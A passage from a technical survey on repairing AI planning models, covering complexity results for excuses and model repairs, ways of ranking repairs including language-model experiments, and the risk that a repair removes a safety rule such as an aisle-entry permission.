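| 66% | 197 | 287 | 440 |
| 100% | 102 | 202 | 437 |

On plans without gaps, the constraint solver timed out less often than the 2023 method but was slower in 88% of cases. So far the solver handles only one positive plan at a time and no negative plans.

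Leaving objects in a plan unspecified saves effort but weakens the evidence the plan provides. For example, a model may omit the fact that washing a glass makes it clean. If a second glass on the bar is already clean, the plan "wash ?g, then fill ?g" works with that glass, and the omission goes unnoticed.

### What a list of plans leaves open

A repair changes what an action does in every plan that uses it, including many that nobody listed as working or failing. Whether it affects those plans as intended depends on which edit the method happens to choose.

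Suppose the robot must announce itself before it enters the aisle, but the model doesn't enforce this. The user supplies a positive plan, in which the robot charges its battery at the dock, announces itself and enters, and a negative plan, in which it enters straight away. Two different one-edit repairs allow the positive plan and rule out the negative one. One requires the robot to have announced itself before it enters, and the other requires it to have charged. If the method picks the charging condition, the robot can charge and then enter unannounced. The user can add that sequence as another negative plan, but in a larger model the next repair may still allow a different unannounced entry.

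Sheng and Bercher (2026) point out in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* that no finite list of plans can express a rule such as "whenever action a occurs, action b eventually follows", because the rule concerns infinitely many plans. For a particular model, a long enough list could still enforce the rule, since only finitely many repairs are possible and each bad one permits at least one plan that the user could forbid. But the user would have to foresee all these plans, so Sheng and Bercher let the user state the rule itself in temporal logic.

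## How hard is it to compute a repair?

A rule is easier to state than a list of plans, but it can make a repair harder to compute, because a program must then account for every plan the model permits instead of simulating a few. Complexity theory makes such comparisons precise by classifying problems according to how fast the worst-case time or memory they need grows with the size of the input.

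### Complexity classes

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so "find the smallest repair" becomes "is there a repair with at most k edits?" Five classes of questions matter most here.

| Class | What a program needs to answer the questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n | Does this plan work? |
| NP | polynomial time, if it can first guess a short solution and then check it | Can three people cover all these shifts? |
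| Σ₂ᵖ | the same, if the check can also use an NP oracle | Is there a move that wins against every reply? |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, however long it takes | Does this task have a plan? |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory | Does this task have a plan, if it uses action schemas? |

The answer to a problem solved by guessing is yes if any possible guess passes the check. An oracle is an imaginary device that solves any problem of a certain kind in one step. Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with P and NP. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, and researchers widely conjecture that the first four are all different.

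A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it, and complete problems are the hardest in their class. To prove that a problem is hard, researchers usually give a reduction from one problem already known to be hard.

Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for tasks without variables. A plan can be too long to write down. For example, thirty facts can represent the digits of a binary counter, and counting from zero to its maximum takes more than a billion steps. But a program can guess a plan one action at a time and store only the current state and the number of steps so far. By Savitch's theorem, a program that doesn't guess needs at most the square of that memory, so the problem is in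 PSPACE.

The problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete with action schemas, because the number of facts can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. If the schemas are fixed and only the objects, initial state and goal vary, it is again in PSPACE. *Relaxing is Hard* (Oates and Bercher) gives the same two results for planners that leave the order of some actions open.

### Deciding whether an excuse exists

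Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that if excuses may add any number of objects, it is undecidable whether a task with action schemas has an excuse (Theorem 1), meaning that no program can answer this question correctly for every such task.

The proof treats each new object as a cell on the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited row of cells. The plan must start with an action that checks that the cells are empty and form a proper row. Other actions carry out the machine's steps, and the goal is for the machine to halt. A machine that halts has used only finitely many cells, so an excuse exists exactly when the machine halts. No program can decide for every machine whether it halts.

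A program could still look for excuses with one new object, then two, and so on. It would eventually find an excuse if one existed, but otherwise it might search forever.

If excuses can add only a polynomial number of objects, deciding whether an excuse exists is exactly as hard as planning (Theorem 4). The problem is PSPACE-complete without variables and EXPSPACE-complete with schemas.

Lemma 3 shows that finding an excuse is no harder than planning. The procedure first checks that the task has no plan, then guesses a changed initial state and checks that the changed task has one. By Savitch's theorem, guessing does not change the complexity class. The published procedure doesn't check that the excuse leaves the goal's variables unchanged, but this check is easy to add. Since only finitely many initial states are possible, a task that has any excuse also has a perfect one, so the result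 covers acceptable, good and perfect excuses.

Lemma 2 shows that planning is no harder than finding excuses. Take any task and add a new fact, say power-on, to the preconditions of every action. Then make two versions of the task, one that starts with the power off and one that starts with it on. The original task has a plan exactly if the power-off version has an excuse and the power-on version has none:

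- If the original task has a plan, switching the power on is an excuse for the power-off version. The power-on version already has a plan, so it has no excuse.
- If the original task has no plan, neither version has one. Any excuse for the power-off version leads to an initial state that is also an excuse for the power-on version, so the answers can't be yes for the first and no for the second.

The warehouse task shows why both versions are necessary. Its power-off version has an excuse, which is to switch on the power and clear the aisle, although the original task has no plan. (If the goal already holds at the start, this test gives the wrong answer, so that case needs a separate check.)

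### Why a supplied plan helps

When the user supplies a plan, the program doesn't have to search for one that may be exponentially long. It can guess a set of edits, simulate the plan in the edited model and check the goal. As Sheng and Bercher point out, a model with |A| actions and |F| facts needs at most 3|A||F| edits, so the guess is short and the problem is in NP.

Lin and Bercher proved in *Change the World* (2021) that the problem is also NP-hard, even with just one plan. This result depends on the limit on the number of edits. Without it, deciding whether a repair exists is usually trivial, since a repair can remove every precondition that blocks the plan.

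An invented example shows how their reduction works. A robot needs clearance to enter an aisle, and each entry uses the clearance up. Calling a supervisor should provide clearance, but all the calls in the model lack this effect. Ada is responsible for aisles 1 and 2, Ben for aisles 2 and 3, and Cem for aisles 3 and 4. Before each entry, the plan has the robot call everyone responsible for that aisle:

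*call Ada, enter 1, call Ada, call Ben, enter 2, call Ben, call Cem, enter 3, call Cem, enter 4*

If repairs may only add effects, giving "call Ada" the effect "clearance" makes the entries to aisles 1 and 2 work. The smallest repair therefore edits the calls to the smallest group of supervisors who together cover all the aisles, here Ada and Cem. Finding such a group is the set covering problem, which is NP-complete. Adding the effect to an entry would help only with the next entry, so it is never better than editing a call.

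If a repair can also remove preconditions, it could avoid the puzzle by letting the robot enter without clearance. Lin and Bercher prevent this by adding many different actions before each entry, all of which need clearance. Removing the precondition from all of them would take more than k edits. A similar trick makes removing delete effects useless, so the problem stays NP-complete.

The smallest repair is easy to find if no effects can be added:

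- If a repair can only remove preconditions, the program walks through the plan and removes each one that isn't met. There is nothing to choose.
- If it can only remove delete effects, then for each unmet precondition it must remove every deletion of that fact since the fact was last true. Again there is nothing to choose.
- If it can do both, each clash between a deletion and a later precondition leaves two options. Choosing the fewest edits that settle every clash is a matching problem with a known polynomial-time solution, and the program can treat each fact separately.

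Repairs that add effects are harder to compute because many earlier actions could supply a missing fact, and adding the effect to any one of them may also fix other failures. A repair that is easy to compute is not necessarily a good one, since the easiest kind deletes every condition that the plan violates.

### Negative plans and action schemas

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-complete with only negative plans. For example, suppose a model has one action, enter, with no preconditions, and there are several reports of failed entries, each listing the facts that were false at the time. To reject all these attempts, the model needs at least one new precondition from each list. The smallest repair is therefore a minimum hitting set, and finding one is NP-complete.

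The published reduction needs a small correction. Its goal includes a fact that is false at the start of every negative plan, so a repair could block all the plans at once by making this fact a precondition. Using an empty goal fixes this. The argument also requires that preconditions can only require facts to be true. Otherwise, two contradictory preconditions would make the action impossible in every state, and two edits would always be enough.

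For models with action schemas, Lin and colleagues prove only that the problem is NP-hard and belongs to NEXPTIME, the class of questions that a program can answer in exponential time if it is allowed to guess. These bounds are very far apart because a list of edits could be exponentially long. A predicate with three arguments can go into an action with five parameters in 5³ = 125 ways, if all the types match, and this number grows exponentially with the number of arguments.

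The upper bound seems too high. The supplied plans have a limited number of steps, and only a limited number of facts at each step matter to some precondition or goal. Any repair should therefore still work with only a polynomial number of its edits. If so, guessing those edits and simulating the plans is enough here too, and the problem is NP-complete.

### Repairing task hierarchies

In hierarchical planning, a repair may have to change the methods so that they can generate a given plan. Lin and Bercher's 2021 paper covers this problem for methods whose steps have a fixed order. This version is NP-complete even without a limit on the number of edits, unlike repairing actions. It is in P if the user says which methods should generate the plan and each of them applies to a different task, because the program then only has to find the fewest insertions and deletions that turn one sequence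 into another.

Lin and Bercher (2023), in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, extend the analysis to methods that leave the order of some steps open. They separate three sources of difficulty:

- The program may not know which method to apply to each task.
- If the same action occurs several times, it may not know which occurrence in the plan matches which step in the hierarchy.
- If an action is missing, it may not know which method should contain it.

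If the user settles the first two matters and the repair can't add actions, the problem is in P. Otherwise, it stays NP-complete, even if the only permitted edit is to remove a constraint on the order of steps. Even after a program removes all of these constraints, it is still hard to tell whether the resulting methods can generate the plan.

Negative plans may make the problem harder. Showing how the methods generate a plan proves that they do, but there is no known short proof that they don't. Lin and Bercher show that the problem with both positive and negative plans is NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ. It is in Σ₂ᵖ because a program can guess the edits and query an NP oracle about each plan. Lin and Bercher leave the problem's exact complexity open.

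### From lists of plans to rules

Sheng and Bercher write their rules as patterns in a version of temporal logic that describes sequences of actions instead of states. A positive constraint requires every sequence that matches the pattern to be a plan, and a negative constraint requires that no matching sequence is a plan. As before, an existential constraint requires at least one plan to match, and a universal constraint requires all plans to match.

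The complexity results cover three ways of writing the pattern. An explicit list names every sequence in full. A length-limited pattern limits how long the sequences can be without spelling out every action. For a robot with three actions, "ten steps, of which only the first is charging" covers 2⁹ = 512 sequences in one short formula. Full temporal logic has no length limit. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a repair with at most k edits exists. Every entry is a completeness result.

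| Constraints | Explicit list | Length-limited patterns | Full temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Negative only | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Existential only | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| Universal only | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any mixture | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

If the sequences are listed explicitly, a program can guess the edits and simulate each sequence, so the problem is in NP. Length-limited patterns may match too many sequences to simulate. For a positive constraint, the program guesses the edits and uses an NP oracle to check whether some matching sequence fails, which puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Sheng and Bercher prove that the problem is hard for this class by letting the edits represent one set of choices and the matching sequences another. A repair then exists if and only if some choice of edits works for every matching sequence. With existential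 constraints, the problem remains in NP because the program can guess the edits together with one matching plan.

In full temporal logic, the pattern alone can be hard to analyse. A model with no actions and a goal that isn't met at the start satisfies a positive constraint only if no sequence matches the pattern. Deciding whether a formula has no matching sequence is already PSPACE-complete.

### Why universal constraints are hard even without edits

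The universal row is PSPACE-complete throughout because checking a single model is already that hard. The proof of hardness is short:

1. Take any planning task. Let the rule be a contradiction, which no sequence of actions satisfies, and let k = 0.
2. With no edits permitted, the only possible "repaired" model is the original one.
3. Any plan would break the rule, so the model meets the universal constraint exactly if the task has no plan.

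A program that solves the repair problem can therefore decide whether any task is unsolvable. Deciding unsolvability is PSPACE-complete, because a program that decides whether a plan exists can reverse its answer. An empty explicit list expresses the same contradiction, so the result holds in every column of the table. The logic doesn't apply to empty sequences, so the proof also rules out the empty plan by adding a final action that requires the old goal and produces a new fact, which becomes the only goal.

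Ordinary rules can cause the same difficulty. To confirm that the warehouse robot always announces itself before entering the aisle, a program has to show that no plan gets the robot there unannounced, which amounts to proving that an altered task is unsolvable.

The problem is in PSPACE because a program can guess the edits and then search for a rule-breaking plan one action at a time, storing only the current state and the parts of the rule that are still unfulfilled.

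Gigante and colleagues require a repaired task to have a plan, so no repair could exist under their definition if the rule were contradictory. They instead prove hardness with a rule that is always true and no allowed edits, so a repair exists exactly if the task already has a plan.

### Changing initial states, goals and preconditions

Gigante and colleagues examine one kind of change at a time, with rules about the states a plan passes through.

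| Constraint | Initial state | Goal | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Universal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME with an NP oracle |

To repair the initial state, a program can try every state that differs from the original in at most k facts, reusing the same memory each time. An existential constraint requires at most one edit to the goal, because if any executable action sequence obeys the constraint's rule, the program can add that sequence's last state to the acceptable final states.

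A universal constraint on a changed goal takes more work. The program counts the goal states that a rule-breaking plan can reach, since a repair must remove all of them. There may be exponentially many such states, but the program stores only the count. It then checks that a rule-abiding plan remains.

The published algorithm for this last check looks for a plan that obeys the rule but doesn't check whether a rule-breaking plan can end in the same state. If the robot could also announce itself inside the aisle, the final state might be the same whether it did so before or after entering. Removing that state from the goal to block the rule-breaking plan would then block the rule-abiding plan too. The algorithm can avoid this mistake by checking, for each possible final state, whether each kind of plan can reach it. This takes only polynomial memory, so the theorem still holds.

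To handle existential constraints on preconditions, Gigante and colleagues give each action a copy that has no preconditions and a cost of 1. The lowest-cost plan that satisfies the constraints shows which preconditions to weaken, and finding it takes polynomial memory.

This shortcut doesn't work for universal constraints, because weakening an action to permit one plan may permit others that violate a constraint. The published procedure guesses all the edits, possibly exponentially many, and then uses an NP oracle to check for plans that violate a constraint. This gives the upper bound in the table, which lies between NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE. No one has proved a matching lower bound, and Gigante and colleagues write that doing so would not be trivial. Sheng and Bercher state that their PSPACE result doesn't improve the upper bound, because their models and edits are different.

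The two papers count edits differently. In Sheng and Bercher's framework, one edit can remove a fact from an action's preconditions. In Gigante and colleagues' framework, one edit to a precondition permits or forbids the action in a single state. In the four-fact warehouse task, removing the precondition aisle-clear from enter increases the number of states where the action is applicable from four to eight. This takes one edit in the first framework and four in the second. With thirty facts, it would still take one edit in the first but more than 268 million in the second. Gigante and colleagues also leave effects unchanged and allow preconditions to be arbitrary logical formulas. Because of these differences, their table can't be read as an extension of Sheng and Bercher's.

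### What the results mean in practice

Worst-case results cover even the most awkward tasks anyone could construct, such as one with a plan full of extra actions that exist only to block a shortcut. Experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot suggest that NP-complete repair problems can be easy on typical inputs, although these experiments used random errors instead of real modelling mistakes.

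Knowing a problem's complexity class also helps in choosing a tool. Solvers for logical formulas and constraints are a natural choice for NP-complete problems, and Lin and Bercher recommend them for that reason. Planners suit many of the PSPACE-complete problems, as the 2010 translation for excuses shows. For the Σ₂ᵖ problems, a program could alternate between proposing edits and looking for a sequence for which they fail.

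Gigante and colleagues conclude that their changes are often no harder to find than a plan, and take this as evidence that the approach is practical. This is too optimistic if it refers to running time, because two problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time, as the slow searches for excuses in the Storage domain suggest. For a task with 100 facts and at most three changes to the initial state, their procedure may have to test 166,751 initial states, and each test is a PSPACE-complete problem. The procedure uses little memory but could take a very long time. They present no implementation, and a practical method would need a better way to search.

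The difference between NP and PSPACE also affects how easily someone else can check a repair. They can confirm that a repaired model accepts a given plan by simulating the plan. But a claim that every plan obeys a rule has no short proof in general, unless NP and PSPACE are equal. Verifying it may require repeating the exhaustive check or reading through a very long certificate.

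## How should one choose among several possible repairs?

An unsolvable task usually has many repairs, and most of the methods described so far choose among them by counting edits. An edit count is easy to compute and minimise, but Bercher and colleagues warn that the smallest repair may not give the most desirable model. They say research on better measures is still at an early stage.

### What an edit count measures

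Preferring the repair with the fewest edits has a statistical justification. *D-VAL* (2021), a paper on comparing planning models, describes the closeness measure by Aineto and colleagues as treating the model that needs the fewest edits to fit an observation as the one most likely to explain it. This holds if errors are independent and equally rare. Suppose a modeller makes each possible error with probability p = 0.01. Each additional edit then makes a repair (1 − p)/p = 99 times less likely, so the smallest repair is the most probable.

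If some errors are more common than others, each edit should instead have the weight ln((1 − p)/p), with its own p. Say a modeller forgets one effect in a hundred but writes a needless precondition in one place out of ten thousand. The weights are then about 4.6 and 9.2, so removing a precondition counts as much as restoring two effects. In the four-fact warehouse task, these weights favour giving announce a new effect over removing aisle-clear from enter. Making announce clear the aisle and making it move the robot into the aisle have the same weight, because either repair restores one effect. The costs in the 2010 work on excuses and in the work of Gragera and colleagues are also weights, but nobody derived them from how often people make each mistake.

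The smallest repair can also leave out edits that the correct model needs. Suppose people step out of the aisle when the robot announces itself and return once it has entered. The correct model needs two edits: announce adds aisle-clear, and enter deletes it. The first edit alone makes the task solvable, so a method that minimises edits never includes the second. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher point out the same weakness in the hitting-set method. An edit count measures how close a repair stays to the original model, including the modeller's mistakes.

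### Comparing structure and behaviour

Bercher and colleagues suggest graph edit distance as another way to favour repaired models close to the original. In a simple version, each action and predicate is a node, and each precondition or effect is a labelled link between two nodes. The distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Renaming a predicate does not increase this distance, whereas a plain text comparison would count every occurrence of the name.

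Two models can behave identically even if their graphs are very different. *Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation*, by Coulter, Ilie and colleagues, gives an example with lights.

| Model | Turning a light on requires | Effects of turning it on |
|---|---|---|
| A | not on | on |
| B | off | on, no longer off |
| C | off | on |

Model B needs the extra predicate "off", which becomes true when someone turns a light off. Changing A into B therefore takes one new node and four changed links, but the two models permit the same sequences of actions. Model C differs from B by only one link, yet it lets someone turn on a light that is already on.

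Coulter and colleagues detect such differences by merging two models into one planning task in which every action happens in both models at once. They add "failure actions", which become applicable when an action is possible in one model but not in the other, and the goal is to use one of them. If the merged task has no plan, the models allow the same action sequences from the given initial state. Otherwise, the plan shows a sequence whose last action is possible in only one model. For B and C, that sequence is turning on a light and then turning it on again. The method requires both models to have the same objects and action names, and it doesn't compare their goals.

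Coulter and colleagues used it to help grade planning models from 86 groups of students. It caught subtle errors that the other checks missed, and when two models differed, the planner usually found a difference in under a second. Proving that two models agree is harder, and Bercher and colleagues note that comparing sets of plans can be PSPACE-complete for ordinary planning.

Comparing behaviour also shows how much a single edit can permit. For example, a warehouse has five robots at the dock and forty aisles, ten of which are listed as clear. Each robot can enter one aisle and then stays there. The goal is to get one robot into an aisle that isn't listed as clear.

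| Model | Edits | Possible entries at the start | Arrangements the robots can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 50 | 161,051 |
| The initial state lists that aisle as clear | 1 | 55 | 248,832 |
| The enter schema no longer requires a clear aisle | 1 | 200 | 115,856,201 |

A user who wants to disturb the model as little as possible should therefore prefer the new fact. But this comparison measures closeness to the old behaviour, which may be wrong. If the modeller mistakenly copied the aisle-clear condition from another kind of robot, all 150 new entries should be possible.

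### Ranking repairs by plausibility

People can often see that one repair is more sensible than another of the same size. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) tried to automate this judgement in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*. They define the likelihood of a repair as the probability of the new model given the old one and the purpose of the change, and estimate it with a large language model. The purpose matters because a likely correction to a faulty description may be an unlikely change to the world. Their tests concern changes to the world.

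In one task, a traveller in city A wants to reach city C. A bus runs from A to the neighbouring city B, but nothing runs from B to C. The prompt lists twenty changes that would each make the trip possible by adding one fact, so counting edits does not distinguish between them. Only two, adding a bus or a taxi from B to C, connect neighbouring cities. The others include adding a taxi between distant cities and placing the traveller somewhere else.

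Caglar and colleagues describe four ways to use the language model:

- It proposes the whole repair by itself.
- A search first collects repairs that work, and the language model picks one.
- The language model lists up to twenty plausible edits in order, and a search looks for a repair among them.
- The language model guides each step of the search. They didn't test this version because it would need too many calls.

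When the language model ranks the edits, each edit costs more than all the more plausible edits combined, so the ranking overrides the number of edits. With costs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, a repair that uses the three most plausible edits costs 7 and is preferred to one that uses only the fourth, which costs 8.

The tests used five domains: the travel domain, a cleaning robot, the standard logistics domain, and simplified versions of the logistics and barman domains. The researchers deleted one to four facts from the initial state of each solvable task and decided in advance which changes were reasonable. For example, a repair could clear chairs and tables from the cleaning robot's path but not walls, and it could make a container clean but not create a finished drink from nothing. Each pair in the table gives the number of GPT-4's repairs that worked, followed by how many of those were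 reasonable.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-4 alone | Search, then GPT-4 picks | GPT-4 ranks, then search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 245 | 164 / 66 | 245 / 63 | 160 / 27 |
| Cleaning robot | 100 | 36 / 7 | 71 / 9 | 18 / 4 |
| Logistics | 69 | 65 / 1 | 69 / 0 | 65 / 4 |
| Simplified barman | 61 | 57 / 34 | 34 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Simplified logistics | 89 | 77 / 28 | 45 / 5 | 10 / 5 |

GPT-4 alone found the most reasonable repairs, 136, which supports Caglar and colleagues' conclusion that the language model did better alone than with either kind of search. But the figures by domain add up to more working repairs for the search that ran first, 464 against 399 for GPT-4 alone. (The published totals for that search are much lower and don't match the domain figures.) The search also stopped after a fixed budget, so some lists may have contained no reasonable option for GPT-4 to pick.

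The results differed when the researchers also supplied a plan that had to work after the repair. GPT-4 alone then gave 493 working repairs for 563 tasks, and 264 of them were reasonable. Ranking the edits first gave only 375 working repairs, but 278 were reasonable.

These figures are for models from 2023. The older GPT-3.5-turbo, working alone, found nine reasonable repairs in 484 unsolvable tasks. Some of the cleaning tasks were too long for the models to process. In a sample answer in the paper, the model put the traveller in two additional cities at once, neither of which had a bus or taxi out. The tests also cover only changes to the initial state, and a change that is easy to imagine may still be wrong to make.

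### Language models as repairers in 2026

In August 2026, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested newer language models on repairing action definitions. They gave 12 of the damaged domains from the 2025 work on negative plans to 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and to the older GPT-4o. One prompt contained only the damaged domain and asked the model to infer from the names what each action should do. The other prompt also included the positive and negative plans. In both cases, the model answered with a list of edits, and no other program corrected the list.

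The table compares some of the results with the hitting-set method. The F₁ score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F₁ | Test plans satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting sets | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, domain only, high effort | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 82% |
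| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with plans, high effort | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, domain only, default effort | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, domain only | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 27% |

GLM 5.2 found most of the errors without seeing any plans, so the names of actions and predicates evidently contain a lot of information that the hitting-set method does not use. Scores also rose quickly, from 0.53 for GPT-OSS-120B, the best model released in 2025, to 0.87 for the best model from the first half of 2026.

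A repair can fix most of the errors and still fail nearly every test. In the Thoughtful domain, every edit that GLM 5.2 made was correct, but it missed 40% of the errors, and its repair satisfied only 6% of the test plans. In Tidybot, however, its repair satisfied all the test plans even though a quarter of its edits were wrong and a quarter of the errors remained.

Adding the plans to the prompt often made the repairs less accurate. The best F₁ score fell from 0.87 to 0.82, although the best share of satisfied plans rose from 85% to 92%. In some cases the plans made the prompt too long for the model's context window, and in others the answer could not be parsed as a list of edits. With the plans and high effort, GPT-OSS-120B gave unparseable answers in eight of the twelve domains and ran out of context in a ninth.

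Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher ran each test once, and they caution that the models may have seen the original domains in training. Their study also leaves out the strongest closed models of 2026, so it doesn't show what the best language models can now do. They suggest combining a language model that ranks the edits with a symbolic method that ensures every test plan is satisfied, but they haven't built this. The combination would resemble the 2023 approach in which GPT-4 ranked edits for a search.

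### Keeping several repairs

All these methods end with one repaired model, even when many fit the evidence. In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) instead keep every repair that fits and choose actions by their expected cost across all of them.

The test used simulated devices with two stages, A and B. A hidden condition determines which combinations of four on-off settings each stage accepts. The given model of this condition is wrong, and a repair is any short logical formula that agrees with six observations. A task offers four routes, each with one combination of settings for A and one for B. A backup option can always complete the task at a cost of 8.

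Let p_A and p_B be the total weights of the repairs that predict success at each stage, and c_A and c_B the costs of trying them. The expected cost of a route is

c_A + p_A · c_B + 8(1 − p_A · p_B).

The controller pays for stage B only if stage A succeeds, and it pays for the backup if either stage fails.

In one recorded task, the most promising route had only a 28% chance of success at stage B, so without a test the backup, at a cost of 8, was the better choice. The controller could also test stage B at a cost of 1. A positive result would reduce the route's expected cost to 3.41, and a negative one would leave the backup at 8. The expected cost with the test was therefore 1 + 0.278 × 3.41 + 0.722 × 8 ≈ 7.72. This was slightly below 8, so the controller ran the test. Stage B accepted the settings, and the whole task cost 4.25.

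Hwang and Won compared three ways of weighting the repairs. The first put all the weight on a single repair written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The second put half the weight on that repair and split the other half equally among all the repairs that fit. The third weighted all the repairs that fit equally. The table gives total costs for 1,536 separate tasks on 24 devices.

| Weights | No tests | Tests cost 0.25 | Tests cost 1 |
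|---|---|---|---|
| All on the AI repair | 9,227 | not tried | not tried |
| Half on the AI repair | 9,030 | 8,323 | 9,019 |
| Equal | 9,264 | 8,378 | 9,132 |

GPT-6 Astra fully recovered 16 of the 48 hidden conditions. This is weak evidence of its ability, because six observations don't determine the answer and the settings had no meaningful names. Keeping the alternatives lowered the total cost by 2.1%, but it helped on 8 devices, made no difference on 7 and hurt on 9. Replacing the AI repair with one chosen mainly for its short formula didn't clearly change the costs.

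Tests helped much less when each one added more to the total. When the total also included resetting the device and getting it to the stage in question, testing no longer reduced it for separate tasks. Testing could still reduce the total when the controller did 64 jobs in a row on the same device and learned from each one. With half the weight on the AI repair, up to four tests per device reduced the total from 8,500 to 8,069.

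Equal weights did even better in this repeated work, with a total of 7,960 and no tests. A controller that trusts a wrong repair can fail to discover the error because it avoids the actions that would reveal it. The controller that trusted the AI repair used the backup on 741 jobs, compared with 571 under equal weights, so it tried fewer routes and saw fewer results. Of the 32 conditions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, ordinary work exposed 16 when the controller trusted the repair and 30 under equal weights.

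### Committing, asking or acting under uncertainty

Committing to one repair has practical advantages because ordinary planners need a single model, which people can also read and correct. Keeping every candidate is feasible for a device with four settings, but a planning domain may have thousands of possible edits and many more combinations. In a larger version of the experiment with eight settings, keeping all the candidates raised the number of correct predictions from 568 to 599 out of 768, but the evidence that it lowered costs was inconclusive.

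A person can often choose between repairs faster than an experiment can, if the program asks about something specific. In the earlier example of the robot that charges its battery, announces itself and enters the aisle, one repair made charging a condition for entering and the other made announcing one. The merged task of Coulter and colleagues would produce a sequence that one repair allows and the other forbids, such as charging and then entering unannounced. Someone who knows the warehouse can say at once whether the robot may do that, without reading any action definitions. Hwang and Won mention an earlier system by Verma, Marpally and Srivastava that keeps several possible models and generates questions to tell them apart. None of the experiments in this section measured how well people answer such questions.

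Acting under uncertainty works best when mistakes do little harm. In the simulated devices, a failed attempt incurs a small penalty and the backup always works, whereas a robot that enters an occupied aisle could injure someone. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for an accident and 10 for asking a reliable person. The robot should then ask whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%, even if one repair is far more plausible than the others.

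The calculation also depends on which candidates it includes. Hwang and Won guarantee that the true condition is among theirs. For an unsolvable task, the candidates should include the original, unrepaired model, because the lack of a plan is not evidence against it. If all the candidates are repairs that let the robot enter, the calculation gives no weight to the possibility that the aisle really is blocked.

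## When does a repair correct a model, and when does it remove a safety rule?

In the warehouse task from the first section, the robot at the dock can announce itself but can't enter the aisle, because aisle-clear is false. If the goal is fixed, any one of exactly five edits makes the task solvable.

| Edit | Shortest plan | What the robot does if the aisle is really blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state gains aisle-clear | enter | drives into the blocked aisle |
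| enter no longer requires aisle-clear | enter | drives into the blocked aisle |
| announce adds aisle-clear | announce, enter | announces itself, then drives into the blocked aisle |
| announce adds at-aisle | announce | announces itself and stays at the dock |
| The initial state gains at-aisle | no actions | stays at the dock |

All five edits rank equally by edit count. Two of them look the most absurd because they declare the robot to be in the aisle, but they leave it at the dock with a wrong record of its position. The other three look more reasonable, yet all of them send the robot into the blocked aisle.

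The 2010 rules for excuses from Göbelbecker and colleagues don't help much either. They cover only changes to the initial state, so they don't apply to the three edits to actions. They also ban changes to the goal's variables, which excludes the edit that starts the robot in the aisle. That leaves aisle-clear as the only acceptable excuse, and therefore the perfect one. The ban stops an excuse from granting the goal, but it has nothing to do with safety.

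### Physical limits and prohibitions

Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to describe the "physics" of a domain, but a modeller can also use a precondition to forbid an action that is physically possible. Both kinds of precondition look the same in the file.

*RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning assistant for fire commanders whose model contains both kinds of precondition. Calling an ambulance to a site requires an available ambulance at the hospital and a road connecting the two, since the ambulance can't get there without one. Sending out big engines requires that someone has alerted the fire chief at the station, although the engines could physically leave without the alert.

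The difference shows when someone tries an action whose precondition is false. If aisle-clear means that no pallets are in the way, a robot that enters regardless gets stuck. If it means that nobody is working in the aisle, the robot can enter but may injure someone.

If a robot once broke the rule by entering the aisle and by luck nobody was hurt, someone may also supply that entry as a positive plan, meaning one known to work. The plan shows that the aisle was physically passable, but it is no evidence that the robot was allowed in.

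### Why permissions may turn up as excuses

Under the conditions of Theorems 5 and 6 in the 2010 paper, good excuses change only static facts or variables on a cycle. Göbelbecker and colleagues don't discuss permissions, but their result suggests that changing a permission stored as a static fact is a natural candidate for an excuse. A designer who wants people to decide when a robot may enter an aisle will not give the robot an action that grants permission, so the permission is static.

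Suppose that entering also requires a charged battery, and the robot's battery is flat but the robot can charge it at the dock. The smallest excuse then contains only the missing permission. The robot is designed so that it cannot give itself permission, but this same design makes the permission one of the changes that a search for excuses will try.

Many domains don't meet the theorems' conditions, so this inference doesn't apply to them. Even in domains that do, the theorems only restrict what a good excuse can contain. The robot may have another way to reach its goal, or some other static fact may be missing. And if the model includes a permission-request action that always succeeds, the permission is no longer static.

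The availability facts that Herzig and colleagues attach to actions are close to permissions. Adding an action's fact to the initial state corrects the model if someone left the action unavailable by mistake, but someone may have disabled it on purpose.

### Four readings of an edit

An edit can mean at least four different things, depending on what the person who adopts it is claiming or asking for. The evidence and authority listed in this table are proposed, not an established standard. The repair methods described so far leave users to decide which meaning applies and what evidence and authority it needs.

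| Reading | Warehouse example | Evidence needed | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false belief | The aisle was clear all along, and a sensor missed it | A fresh observation of the aisle | Anyone able to check |
| Asking for a change in the world | Somebody should clear the aisle | Confirmation that somebody has cleared it | Whoever controls the aisle |
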